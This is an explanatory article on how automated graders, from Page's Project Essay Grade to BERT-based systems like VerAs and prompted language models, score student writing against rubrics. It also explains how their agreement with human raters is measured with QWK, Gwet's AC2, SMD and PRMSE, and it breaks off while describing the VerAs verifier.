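# How reliably neural systems score student writing against human rubrics, and where agreement breaks down

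## What does an automated grader do with a student's text?

Automated scoring uses a computer program to score a student's essay, lab report or written answer, and the score is usually meant to match what a trained human reader would have given. The idea dates from the 1960s, and testing companies have sold automated scoring since the late 1990s. Schools, universities and US states now use it on work ranging from practice drafts to official examinations. The programs range from weighted sums of word counts to general-purpose language models, but nearly all are measured against a written scoring guide and the scores people have given while following it.

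### Rubrics

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes what earns each score. Those descriptions distinguish it from a checklist, where the reader only ticks what is present, and from a scale that runs from "poor" to "excellent" without describing each rating.

*VerAs* (Atil, Sheikhi Karizaki and Passonneau, 2024), a study of automated scoring for college lab reports, includes the rubric for a physics report on the pendulum. The rubric has seven criteria, or dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. The first is whether the student states the research question. A report earns 5 if it correctly asks what affects the period of a pendulum (the time of one full swing) and lists the three variables under study: mass, angle of release and string length. A correct question with an incomplete list earns 4. A wrongly stated question earns 2 if the three variables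 are there and 1 if they are missing, and a report that doesn't address the criterion gets 0. The rater therefore has to judge both whether the question is right and whether the list is complete, and give one score for both. In the rubric for a second report, on Newton's second law, the score for experimental error is a sum, with one point for discussing one random error and another point for discussing more.

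An analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, while a holistic rubric gives the whole text a single score. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the American testing company ETS, includes a sample holistic rubric for an invented admissions essay, in which a 5 is a well-articulated response that conveys its meaning clearly, a 3 is obviously flawed but competent, and a 1 has fundamental deficiencies. Making one decision is quicker than making seven, which suits a large examination, but a single score tells the student very little. Two pendulum reports with opposite strengths can both total 20 out of 35, and a program can get the total right while getting every dimension wrong.

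Which kind of score matters depends on its use. *Distinguishing Formative Assessment from Other Educational Assessment Labels* (2012) gives widely used definitions from the Council of Chief State School Officers (CCSSO), which represents the heads of US state education departments. It defines formative assessment as a process during instruction in which teachers and students use feedback to adjust what they do next. Summative assessment takes place after teaching has ended and is used to decide a grade, judge a programme or meet a legal requirement. Tests given every few months fall between the two, and CCSSO complained that vendors had marketed many of them as formative. Similarly, an automated grader can return a score in seconds, but the score is formative only if someone uses it to change the next draft or lesson.

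### How people produce the reference scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the US government's recurring test of what schoolchildren know. In 2022, 231 people scored about 1.5 million written answers on its reading test, roughly 6,500 each. NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for the test, has published the scoring procedure in detail.

For each question, specialists start from 200 sample responses and choose the papers that will train the scorers. Some become anchor papers, which are real student answers that define what a 1, a 2 or a 3 looks like. After studying the anchors, scorers work alone through one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 papers, usually starting with the easier set. The trainer counts how many people gave each score, may ask someone to defend their score, and then announces the correct score. For long answers, and for short answers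 with complicated scoring guides, each scorer must also take a qualifying test on papers that already have agreed scores.

Checks continue once the real scoring starts. The NAEP system presents each answer in isolation, so a scorer cannot see how the same student did on other questions. It also sends a sample to a second scorer, about 5% of answers in large assessments and 25% in small ones, and supervisors reread about 5% of each scorer's work. On its state writing test, the Florida Department of Education mixed in essays that experts had already scored, which scorers could not tell from the rest. These made up about one essay in seven, and the state also had 20% of essays scored again. On some high-stakes tests, two people score every essay, the second score counts towards the result, and a more experienced reader settles any gap of more than a point.

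All this reduces disagreement between scorers but does not eliminate it. Across the 40 prompts of NAEP's 2007 writing test, two trained scorers using a six-level scale gave the same score between 51% and 75% of the time, according to NCES. On scales like this, most of the remaining differences are a single point, but a large minority of students would still have received a different score from another reader.

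Some of that comes from the wording of the rubric. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric whose top score originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. Test developers changed this to a response that includes the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type raised agreement between raters by up to 30%, and the Center holds that the scores lost no validity. But raters no longer have to decide whether an explanation is thorough, which is harder to agree on and arguably closer to what a teacher wants to know.

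Developers use human scores as the reference mostly because no instrument measures the quality of an argument independently of readers. To find out whether a program works, they compare its scores with those of people who followed the rubric. ETS concludes that the evidence for an automated score can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human ratings behind it.

### Counting features

ETS divides automated scoring into two steps. One algorithm extracts information from the text, and another turns that information into a score. Today's graders differ mainly in how much of each step people design and how much is learned in training.

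In the oldest kind of automated grader, people choose which features of the text to extract. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist, began Project Essay Grade in 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, he coined the words "trin" and "prox". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that tends to accompany a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Computers in 1967 could not measure trins, so Page set out to predict teachers' judgements from proxes.

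At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program computed 30 proxes for each one, among them length in words, commas, apostrophes, spelling errors and average word length. Multiple regression, a standard statistical technique, then found the weights that brought a weighted sum of the proxes as close as possible to the teachers' judgements:

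predicted score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Each x is one prox, measured in standard deviations from its average across the essays, and each b is its weight. Essay length (0.32) and variation in word length (0.30) had the largest weights. An essay one standard deviation longer than average, but otherwise the same, therefore got a predicted score about a third of a standard deviation higher. The number of commas correlated at 0.34 with the teachers' judgements but had a weight of only 0.09, presumably because commas add little to the prediction once length and vocabulary are included.

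The predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' judgements, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Page then applied weights fitted on 138 essays to 138 essays by other students. The judges were four teachers and the computer, and correlations between pairs of them ran from 0.44 to 0.61. Page printed these correlations in a table without labels and asked readers to pick out the computer.

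The result was remarkable for its time, though the teachers agreed only moderately with one another, which made for a low standard to match. The program also largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not have changed the essay's length, average word length or number of commas.

Critics objected that a computer could not judge originality. Page responded in 1966 with a study in which 32 Connecticut English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 proxes, which included counts of commas and long words, were reweighted for each trait and had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings for creativity and 0.69 with those for mechanics. Page attributed the machine's apparent trouble with creativity to the teachers' inconsistency in rating it. But because the proxes predicted creativity about as well as mechanics, they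 may have been tracking a general impression of essay quality that influenced all five ratings.

High computing costs held the method back for about two decades. By 1995 Page was working with 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing examination, each scored by at least two people, and used 1,014 of them to tune the program (Education Week, 1995). The same article noted that human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, which is why length works so well as a prox. ETS's own program, e-rater, entered commercial use in 1999 and has features closer to those a writing teacher would name, including grammar, usage, mechanics and vocabulary sophistication.

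A grader of this kind takes in a list of measurements and outputs a number. Setting its weights requires hundreds or thousands of essays with human scores. The rubric affects the grader only through the scores of the people who followed it.

### Training a neural network on scored texts

A trained neural grader doesn't use the handmade list. It takes in the text as a sequence of words and word fragments and converts each one into a long series of numbers. Successive layers then adjust those numbers according to the surrounding words, so that order and context affect the score. A final layer converts the result into a score, or into a probability for each possible score.

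Developers usually start with a network that has already been trained on general text. A common choice is BERT, which Google trained on a lot of text by hiding words and having the network predict them. Developers then train the network further on student work that people have already scored. The network scores each text, a formula called the loss measures how far off the score was, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights, often many millions of them, to reduce the error. After many rounds, developers test the network on scored texts they kept out of training, because a low loss on the training texts could mean that the network had merely memorised them.

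These systems take in a whole text and output scores, and they learn what a good score is only from human scores. VerAs, the lab-report system of Atil and colleagues, was trained on 1,666 scored reports and gives the probability of each score from 0 to 5 on each dimension. Its input includes the report and the heading of the dimension, but not the descriptions of the score levels. As is usual with this method, VerAs must be retrained for each new set of assignments. The method is also opaque, because a network's weights have no labels like those in Page's table, where anyone could read the 30 weights and object to one of them.

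### Giving a language model the rubric

The newest approach uses a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, without training it on scored student work. The model has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a passage and to follow instructions. The teacher or developer writes a prompt containing the assignment, the rubric, the student's text and an instruction such as "give a score from 0 to 5 on each dimension and explain it". The model generates its reply piece by piece, and the score is one part of that reply. Researchers call this "zero-shot" marking if the prompt contains no scored examples and "few-shot" marking if it contains a few. Developers can also train a language model further on thousands of scored essays, but it then belongs with the trained graders above.

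With this method, the teacher gives the grader the complete rubric, including the level descriptions, and needs no human scores to begin. The grader can return comments as well as scores, which makes it attractive for formative use. But the teacher still needs human scores to check whether the model gives a 4 where a trained rater would, and rewording the prompt or just running it again can change the result.

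A model scoring from a zero-shot prompt is rather like a new NAEP scorer who has received the scoring guide but skipped the training. Human scorers learn what words like "adequate" or "thorough" mean in practice from anchor papers and the trainer's corrections. A zero-shot prompt includes neither, so the model has to rely on its general training to interpret those words.

### When the machine and the human differ

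Suppose an automated grader gives a report 3 on some dimension and the human rater gave it 4. The rater may have made a mistake, the rubric's description of a 4 may be loose enough to allow either score, or the program may have responded to something outside the rubric. One such difference isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it is easy to dismiss because two people would often have differed by as much.

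ETS explains why it is misleading to compare human-machine agreement with agreement between two humans. If a testing programme assigns raters to papers at random, the difference between two human scores reflects the raters' individual quirks and can correlate with a characteristic of the student only by chance. The difference between a program's score and a person's reflects the human rater's quirks too, but it may also include a systematic part. For example, if a program gives too much credit for length, a student who writes concisely will lose marks on every essay. Running the program again will repeat the mistake, whereas a second human reader would bring different quirks.

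An automated grader's scores can agree closely with human scores overall even if the two measure different things. ETS points out that reliable reading and mathematics scores are often highly correlated, though they measure different skills. It therefore also wants evidence on whether the differences between human and program scores follow a pattern across groups of students, what information the program uses, and whether nonsense can earn a high score.

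Human raters may share a bias, for instance towards long essays. A grader trained on their scores will reproduce the bias, so the human and machine scores will match and comparing them will not reveal it.

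## How is agreement with human raters measured?

Researchers condense the comparison between human and machine scores into a few statistics, and the choice of statistic can decide which of two graders looks better. Suppose a person scores ten essays from 1 to 4, and two automated graders then score the same ten:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
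| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Grader A scores three essays one point too high and matches the person on the other seven. Grader B never gives a 1 or a 4. It gives the two weakest essays the same 2 as the three above them, and the two strongest the same 3 as the three below them. A teacher could not use B to identify the students in most trouble. Pulling scores towards the middle in this way is called score compression.

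### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the percentage of texts to which both scorers give the same score, which is 70% for A and 60% for B. Adjacent agreement is the percentage on which they differ by no more than one point, which is 100% for both graders. High adjacent agreement is easy to achieve on a short scale. A program that gave every one of these essays a 3 would be within one point of the human rater on eight out of ten.

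Scales with many points need their own definition of "adjacent". Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, count two marks as adjacent if they are at most three points apart on the percentage scale that UK universities use.

Exact agreement also depends on how the human scores are distributed. If 80 essays out of 100 earn a 2, a program that always gives a 2 has 80% exact agreement. That figure is called the majority-class baseline, and exact agreement no higher than the baseline isn't evidence that a program can tell essays apart. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) treats exact agreement as a secondary statistic because uneven distributions can skew it.

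### Correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation measures only how similarly they order the texts. The most common version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and then computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. Texts with the same score share the average of their places, so if a rater's lowest scores are two 1s and three 2s, the 1s each get rank 1.5 and the 2s each get rank 4.

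Spearman's correlation with the human scores is 0.90 for both A and B. B sorts the essays into only two groups, but it never ranks a weaker essay above a stronger one, and rank correlation depends almost entirely on order.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, argue that correlation should not be the main measure of a grader, because students receive scores rather than ranks. A program that marked every script ten points too low would correlate perfectly with the human marks but give many students a lower class of degree. They suggest reporting rank correlation alongside a measure of agreement to help diagnose errors. Low agreement with high rank correlation means that the program orders the scripts roughly correctly but uses the wrong scale.

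### Quadratic weighted kappa

Kappa statistics correct for the agreement that two scorers would reach by luck. The original version, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed exact agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. But Cohen's kappa treats a one-point miss and a three-point miss as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard statistic in research on essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

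QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of texts that got score i from the first scorer and j from the second. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each scorer kept the same overall mix of scores but assigned them to texts at random. Disagreements are weighted by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and a three-point gap counts nine times as much.

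Grader A's scores differ from the human scores by one point on three of ten essays, so its average squared gap is 0.3. The chance figure is the average squared gap over all 100 pairings of a human score with one of A's scores. It is 2.1, so A's QWK is 1 − 0.3/2.1 = 0.86. Grader B's scores differ by one point on four essays, so its average squared gap is 0.4. Its chance figure is 1.3, so its QWK is 1 − 0.4/1.3 = 0.69.

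The two graders' actual errors are similar, and most of the difference in QWK comes from the chance figure. B's scores are all near the middle of the scale, so even random scoring with B's mix of 2s and 3s would rarely miss the human score by much. B therefore has less room to improve on chance.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a formula that separates the ingredients:

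QWK ≈ r × 2σₘσₕ / (σₘ² + σₕ² + (μₘ − μₕ)²)

Here r is Pearson's correlation, the σs are the standard deviations of the machine and human scores, and the μs are their averages. The fraction is 1 if the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread, and smaller otherwise. For A the calculation is 0.896 × 0.956 = 0.857. For B it is 0.878 × 0.788 = 0.692. B's scores follow the human scores almost as closely as A's but have only half the spread.

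Published studies often give ranges of QWK verbal labels. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of scoring argumentative essays dimension by dimension, calls a QWK of 0.60 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and anything from 0.80 upwards "almost perfect". By that convention, B is in substantial agreement with a person whose 1s and 4s it never reproduces. The study also notes that the squared penalty is fixed in advance and need not match what the rubric means. QWK penalizes confusing a 1 with a 2 as much as confusing a 2 with a 3, even though on some rubrics the first step separates a fail from a pass and the second separates two kinds of adequate work.

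### Krippendorff's alpha and the standardised mean difference

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as QWK, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but its expected disagreement is that between two scores drawn at random from the pooled scores of all the raters. Alpha can therefore be used with any number of raters, and with datasets in which some raters skipped some texts. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena) lists among kappa's limitations that it compares only two raters. With squared distances between scores, alpha is 0.86 for Grader A and 0.71 for Grader B, close to their QWKs.

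The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures whether a machine is lenient or harsh overall. It is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of either the human scores or both sets pooled. A's average is 2.8 and the person's is 2.5. The pooled standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so A's SMD is 0.30. B's SMD is 0 because its two generous scores cancel out its two harsh ones. An SMD near zero shows only that the machine and human averages are close, so B's weakest and strongest students could still each be scored a point too high or too low.

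| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 60% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QWK | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| SMD | 0.30 | 0 |

### The testing industry's criteria

In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS published *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, and testing programmes still use its numerical criteria:

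- The QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The SMD should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning behind the 0.70 correlation in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. At that level, the machine's scores account for about half the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49), and error makes up the rest. The figure is a convention based on this share of variance, not on evidence about how much scoring error is acceptable for students.

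Grader A passes on QWK but fails on SMD, with twice the permitted difference, while Grader B passes on SMD and narrowly fails on QWK. The second criterion can't be checked because it needs another human rater, and the example has only one. If two human raters had a QWK of 0.75 on these essays, both graders would be within the limit. If they had a QWK of 0.80, B would be 0.11 below the human raters' QWK and would fail that criterion too.

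A and B both fail under a strict reading, but adjusting their scores would fix only A's problem. Casabianca and colleagues note that developers can reset the average and spread of a machine's scores after training, but cannot change the correlation. Subtracting 0.3 from each of A's scores would bring its SMD to 0 and raise its QWK to 0.90, and A would then deserve to pass. Stretching B's scores to match the spread of the person's would raise its QWK from 0.69 to 0.88, so B would pass too, but it would still give the same score to essays that deserve a 1 and essays that deserve a 2.

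Testing programmes add to these criteria or drop parts of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, also requires that exact agreement between machine and human be no more than 5.25 percentage points below that between two humans. Where an essay score is the sum of two raters' scores, there is no second human total to compare with, so Texas applies only the 0.70 and 0.15 limits.

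### Why QWK alone misleads

Researchers have criticised QWK for years but mostly still use it. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, tested how QWK is affected by the number of essays, the balance between common and rare scores, and the length of the scale. They used a public essay dataset and synthetic datasets they built. They found scenarios in which QWK was unstable or misleading, and recommend using other measures instead, particularly variants of Gwet's AC2.

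A single score can change QWK substantially when the sample is small. If Grader A had given the last of the ten essays a 2 instead of a 4, its QWK would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.63. The same slip among a thousand essays would barely change QWK, so a QWK from a small class is not very informative without some estimate of its uncertainty.

Imbalance matters because the chance correction depends on the mix of scores. Yannakoudakis and Cummins give an example in which a program agrees with a human on 80 of 100 pass/fail essays in each of two sets. Kappa is 0.60 in the first set, where the human passes 50 essays, but 0.49 in the second, where the human passes 80. They also simulated 5,000 essay scores on a five-point scale and moved a quarter of them by two points. As they bunched the correct scores more tightly around the middle, nearly every agreement statistic changed, even though the error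 rate stayed the same. A QWK from a class of mostly average essays is therefore not comparable with one from a national sample.

Doewes and colleagues use a small example to show how the range of scores affects QWK. One rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 2, 1 and 3. QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78. The raters still disagree on the first two essays by one point each, but the third essay's score is now further from the others, which raises the disagreement expected by chance.

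Doewes and colleagues then looked for the same kind of effect in real data. They trained simple scoring models on essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition whose dataset became the field's standard test. Each ASAP essay has scores from two raters, which a researcher can average or add. For one essay prompt, a ridge regression model (a form of the weighted-sum method that Page used) had a QWK of 0.66 against the averaged human scores and 0.74 against the sums. Although the raters' judgements were the same in both cases, the model would fail the 0.70 rule with averaged scores and meet it with summed scores.

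QWK can also favour a grader with more wrong scores. A grader that gives the five weakest essays in the example a 1 and the five strongest a 4 has an exact agreement of 40%, lower than A's or B's. But its scores are so spread out that the disagreement expected by chance is very large. Its QWK is therefore 0.82 and its SMD is 0, so it passes both of those criteria. It would probably fail Texas's additional check on exact agreement.

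### Gwet's AC2

The statistician Kilem Gwet developed a different correction for chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement statistics, presents it as a response to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low although the raters agree on nearly everything. It has two versions, AC1 for unordered categories and AC2 for ordered scores.

Cohen's kappa treats every score as a possible guess, made in proportion to the rater's overall mix of scores. If both raters pass most essays, they would often agree by guessing, so kappa discounts their agreement heavily. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on texts that are hard to score, and estimated the share of such texts from how evenly the scores are distributed. For unweighted scores on a scale with g levels, the chance agreement is

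Pₑ = (1 / (g − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

where πₖ is the average of the two raters' shares of score k. The sum shrinks when most texts get the same score. In the pass/fail example, Gwet's coefficient is 0.60 for the balanced set and 0.67 for the unbalanced one, where kappa fell to 0.49. AC2 adds weights, so that near misses earn partial credit. Yannakoudakis and Cummins were already recommending the coefficient with quadratic weights in 2015, eleven years before Albatarni and Elsayed.

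On the ten essays, though, AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.89 for Grader A and 0.88 for Grader B, so it barely reflects the compression in B's scores that lowered its QWK to 0.69. This is because a one-point miss on a four-point scale still gets eight-ninths of the credit for an exact match, and AC2 makes a smaller correction for chance agreement than QWK does. A program that gave all ten essays a 3 would have an AC2 of 0.70 and a QWK of 0.

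AC2 is steadier than QWK when some scores are rare, which makes it better for comparing datasets, but QWK is more sensitive to graders that keep their scores near the middle of the scale. The 0.70 threshold for QWK would mean almost nothing if a testing programme applied it to AC2 unchanged. Neither statistic replaces a table that shows, for each human score from 1 to 4, how many essays the machine gave each score.

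Another variant, normalised QWK, divides QWK by the highest value possible given how often each scorer gives each score. Corsi and colleagues report it to separate errors in ranking essays from errors of scale. Graders A and B both have a normalised QWK of 1, since neither reverses the order of two essays. Normalised QWK helps diagnose a grader's errors but is a poor headline figure.

### How far human markers agree

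Trained raters also disagree outside tests like NAEP, and Corsi and colleagues collect figures from UK universities. In 1997 Dracup compared first and second markers in psychology degrees and found correlations from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. Correlations for optional units were lower, and some were indistinguishable from zero. In 1990 Laming analysed pairs of markers who had independently scored the same university exam answers and found correlations from 0.47 to 0.72. Correlations leave out any consistent difference in harshness between two markers, so the actual marks may have differed by more than these figures suggest.

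In *An LLM-Powered Assessment Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) for Higher Education* (Vatankhah Barenji, Salimi and Khoshgoftar, 2026), two lecturers independently scored 50 essays from a first-year engineering course with a detailed rubric. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.63. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between essays, was 0.71. They then met to settle their differences, and the agreed scores became the reference for an automated grader.

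Agreement between human raters also varies widely across large datasets of school and learner essays. Uto calculated the human-human QWK for each of the eight ASAP essay prompts and got values from 0.63 to 0.85, averaging 0.75. For ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners that trained raters scored on six separate dimensions such as grammar and cohesion, the values ranged from 0.47 to 0.52. A fixed threshold of 0.70 is therefore below human-human agreement on some ASAP prompts and above it on every ELLIPSE dimension, which is part of the reason for also using a criterion relative to human-human agreement.

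### The ceiling on agreement

A machine can agree with human raters more closely than the raters agree with one another, even without being a particularly good judge. Corsi and colleagues call the UK marker correlations "both a benchmark and a ceiling" for their own machine-marking results, but the correlations are a reasonable benchmark and not a ceiling.

The argument comes from classical test theory, which treats each human score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average that a very large pool of trained raters would give the text. The errors are each rater's slips and quirks, and the theory assumes they are unrelated to the true score and to each other.

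Suppose that scores from individual raters have a variance of 1, with 0.70 coming from true differences between essays and 0.30 from error. Two raters share only the true part, so their correlation is 0.70. An ideal grader that always gives the true score also has a covariance of 0.70 with any one rater, but its scores contain no error, so their standard deviation is only √0.70, or 0.837. Its correlation with that rater is therefore 0.70 / 0.837 = 0.84, the highest any independent grader can reach against one of these raters. This is higher than the correlation between two raters because only one of the two sets of scores contains error. In general, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two raters.

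Studies often compare the machine with the average of two human scores. Uto shows that averaging cancels some of the error and raises the ceiling to 0.91 in this example. He also calculates a "human-like ceiling", the agreement with the averaged score that a grader would reach if its errors were as large as a single rater's. This ceiling is √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater's scores (0.70 here) and ρ₂ is the reliability of the average of two (0.82), which gives 0.76. A machine no more accurate than an ordinary rater should therefore beat the human-human figure of 0.70, because it is compared with a less noisy target.

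| Correlation between two raters | Ideal grader against one rater | Ideal grader against the average of two | Grader with one rater's level of error, against the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The first row uses the lowest correlation in the Dracup and Laming ranges. At that correlation, even an ideal grader would reach only 0.69 against a single marker and would fail the 0.70 criterion because of the markers' inconsistency.

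Uto tested the formulas on simulated data, with 1,000 responses scored from 0 to 10. When the raters were very noisy, the two raters had a QWK of 0.48 with each other. The averaged scores had a QWK of 0.80 with the true scores, and the formula had predicted 0.81.

Uto then compared real graders with these ceilings. A standard BERT-based grader that he trained on ASAP beat the human-human QWK on five of the eight prompts but beat the human-like ceiling on only three. On ELLIPSE, the same kind of grader averaged 0.54, above the 0.50 between human raters but below the human-like ceiling of 0.58. By the usual comparison, it would appear to have outperformed human raters, although one more human rater would probably have done slightly better. More elaborate published systems averaged 0.82 on ASAP and 0.69 on ELLIPSE, both above the human-like ceiling, although Uto cautions that their set-ups differed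 from his. They remained well below the ideal ceilings of 0.93 and 0.82.

If a machine agrees with single raters more closely than they agree with each other, that is stronger evidence of better judgement than exceeding the human-human figure against an average of raters, but it still isn't proof. Suppose the raters who correlate at 0.70 are compared with a machine that correlates at 0.71 with each of them. Dividing 0.71 by 0.837 removes the effect of the raters' error and gives the machine a correlation of about 0.85 with the true score, compared with 0.84 for a single rater. About 28% of the variation in the machine's scores is then unrelated to the true score. Some or all of that may be systematic error, whereas a human rater's error is partly random.

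A correlation above the ceiling is a warning sign. In the engineering course, the automated grader later scored 100 more essays, and its scores correlated at 0.89 with the instructors'. If the instructors' 0.71 is a fair estimate of their reliability, even an ideal grader would correlate at only 0.84 with one of them. The 0.71 came from just 50 essays and could easily be too low. But the instructors were also reviewing the system's output, and a person who has already seen a 75 is more likely to give a score near 75 than one who marks blind, so the 0.89 partly reflects the system's influence on their scores.

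The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), a statistic from ETS researchers, measures how much better the machine's scores predict the true score than giving everyone the average would. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for no improvement, and noisy human raters don't lower its maximum. Casabianca and colleagues illustrate it with a picture-description question from an English test for schoolchildren. The two human scores had a correlation of 0.82 and the machine's PRMSE was 0.99, so nearly all the disagreement between machine and human on that question came from error in the human scores.

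PRMSE can be calculated only if at least some responses have two or more human scores, and in that study only 568 of the 11,532 test takers had them. PRMSE can also give a different result from the usual criteria. Casabianca and colleagues found one question with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. Under the simple model above, those three figures cannot all be true of the same set of responses, so either an estimate from a small sample was badly off or the raters' errors were not independent.

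The assumption that raters' errors are independent is the one most likely to fail. Uto notes that if raters are biased in the same direction, averaging their scores does not remove the shared error, and an ideal grader's maximum agreement with them may be lower than the formula gives. A grader that has learned the shared bias may even agree with the raters more closely than one that scores every essay correctly.

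## How well does a trained neural network score lab reports?

Atil and colleagues presented VerAs, a neural network trained to grade college lab reports, at the Artificial Intelligence in Education conference in July 2024. Its total scores agreed fairly closely with those of human raters, but it was less good at matching their judgments of the strengths and weaknesses within a report. On the hardest dimension, it gave no credit to most of the students who had earned some.

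### The reports and the raters

The reports came from a large college physics course for engineering and life-science students. In one assignment, students worked out what affects a pendulum's period. In the other, on Newton's second law, they measured how a system's acceleration changes with the force on it. The pendulum rubric has seven dimensions and the Newton rubric has eight, each scored from 0 to 5, so the maximum totals are 35 and 40. Atil and colleagues trained VerAs on 1,666 reports, used 209 more to choose its settings, and tested it on another 208 (102 on the pendulum and 106 on Newton's law). The average report had about 26 sentences.

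Teaching assistants had already graded these reports, but too generously for their grades to make good training data. For *The Ideal versus the Real Deal in Assessment of Physics Lab Report* (Passonneau, Koenig and colleagues, 2023), trained raters rescored the reports with a more detailed rubric. The pendulum reports averaged 89% from the assistants and 59% from the raters, and the Newton's law reports averaged 92% and 43%. The correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.32 for the pendulum reports and 0.19 for the Newton's law reports.

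The raters were four advanced computer science undergraduates who had taken one to three years of physics. They practised on sets of five or six reports, met twice a week to discuss their differences, and helped revise the rubric until it no longer needed changes. Passonneau and colleagues were interested in the students' scientific writing, so the raters scored only the discussion and conclusion sections, and VerAs did not need to process graphs.

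During the real scoring, each batch included a few reports that all four raters scored, without knowing which ones they were. The human-human agreement that Atil and colleagues cite, a Pearson correlation of 0.72 for the pendulum and 0.69 for Newton's law, comes from these shared reports. Passonneau and colleagues calculated the correlations within each report, rather than across many students as is usual. For a pendulum report, they correlated one rater's seven scores with another's, averaged over all six pairs of raters, and then averaged over reports. The figures therefore measure how far the raters agreed about each student's strong and weak points. Krippendorff's alpha, which unlike a correlation also penalises differences in harshness, averaged about 0.61 across the pendulum batches and 0.60 across the Newton batches.

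The scores were also very unevenly spread. On the pendulum dimension for stating the research question, 68% of the ratings were 5s, and on the sixth dimension of the Newton rubric, 68% were 0s.

### How VerAs turns a report into scores

A student may address a rubric dimension in only two or three sentences of a report. VerAs therefore uses a verifier to pick out the sentences relevant to each dimension and a grader to score them. Atil and colleagues adapted this two-part design from question-answering systems that search many documents for an answer.

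The verifier contains two neural networks, one for the dimension's heading and one for the student's sentences. Each network converts its text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the networks so that the embedding of a relevant sentence points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the dimension. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · s) / (|q| × |s|)

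Here q is the dimension's embedding and s is the sentence's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The verifier averages the three highest similarities in the report and converts that average, D, into a probability that the report deserves any credit on the dimension:

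probability of credit = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(D − 0.5)))

Average similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. If the verifier finds nothing that deserves credit, the report gets 0 on that dimension. Otherwise the three sentences go to the grader.

The verifier learned only from whether the human score on each dimension was above 0, with a loss that gives extra weight to the rarer outcome. Nobody had marked the relevant sentences in the training reports.

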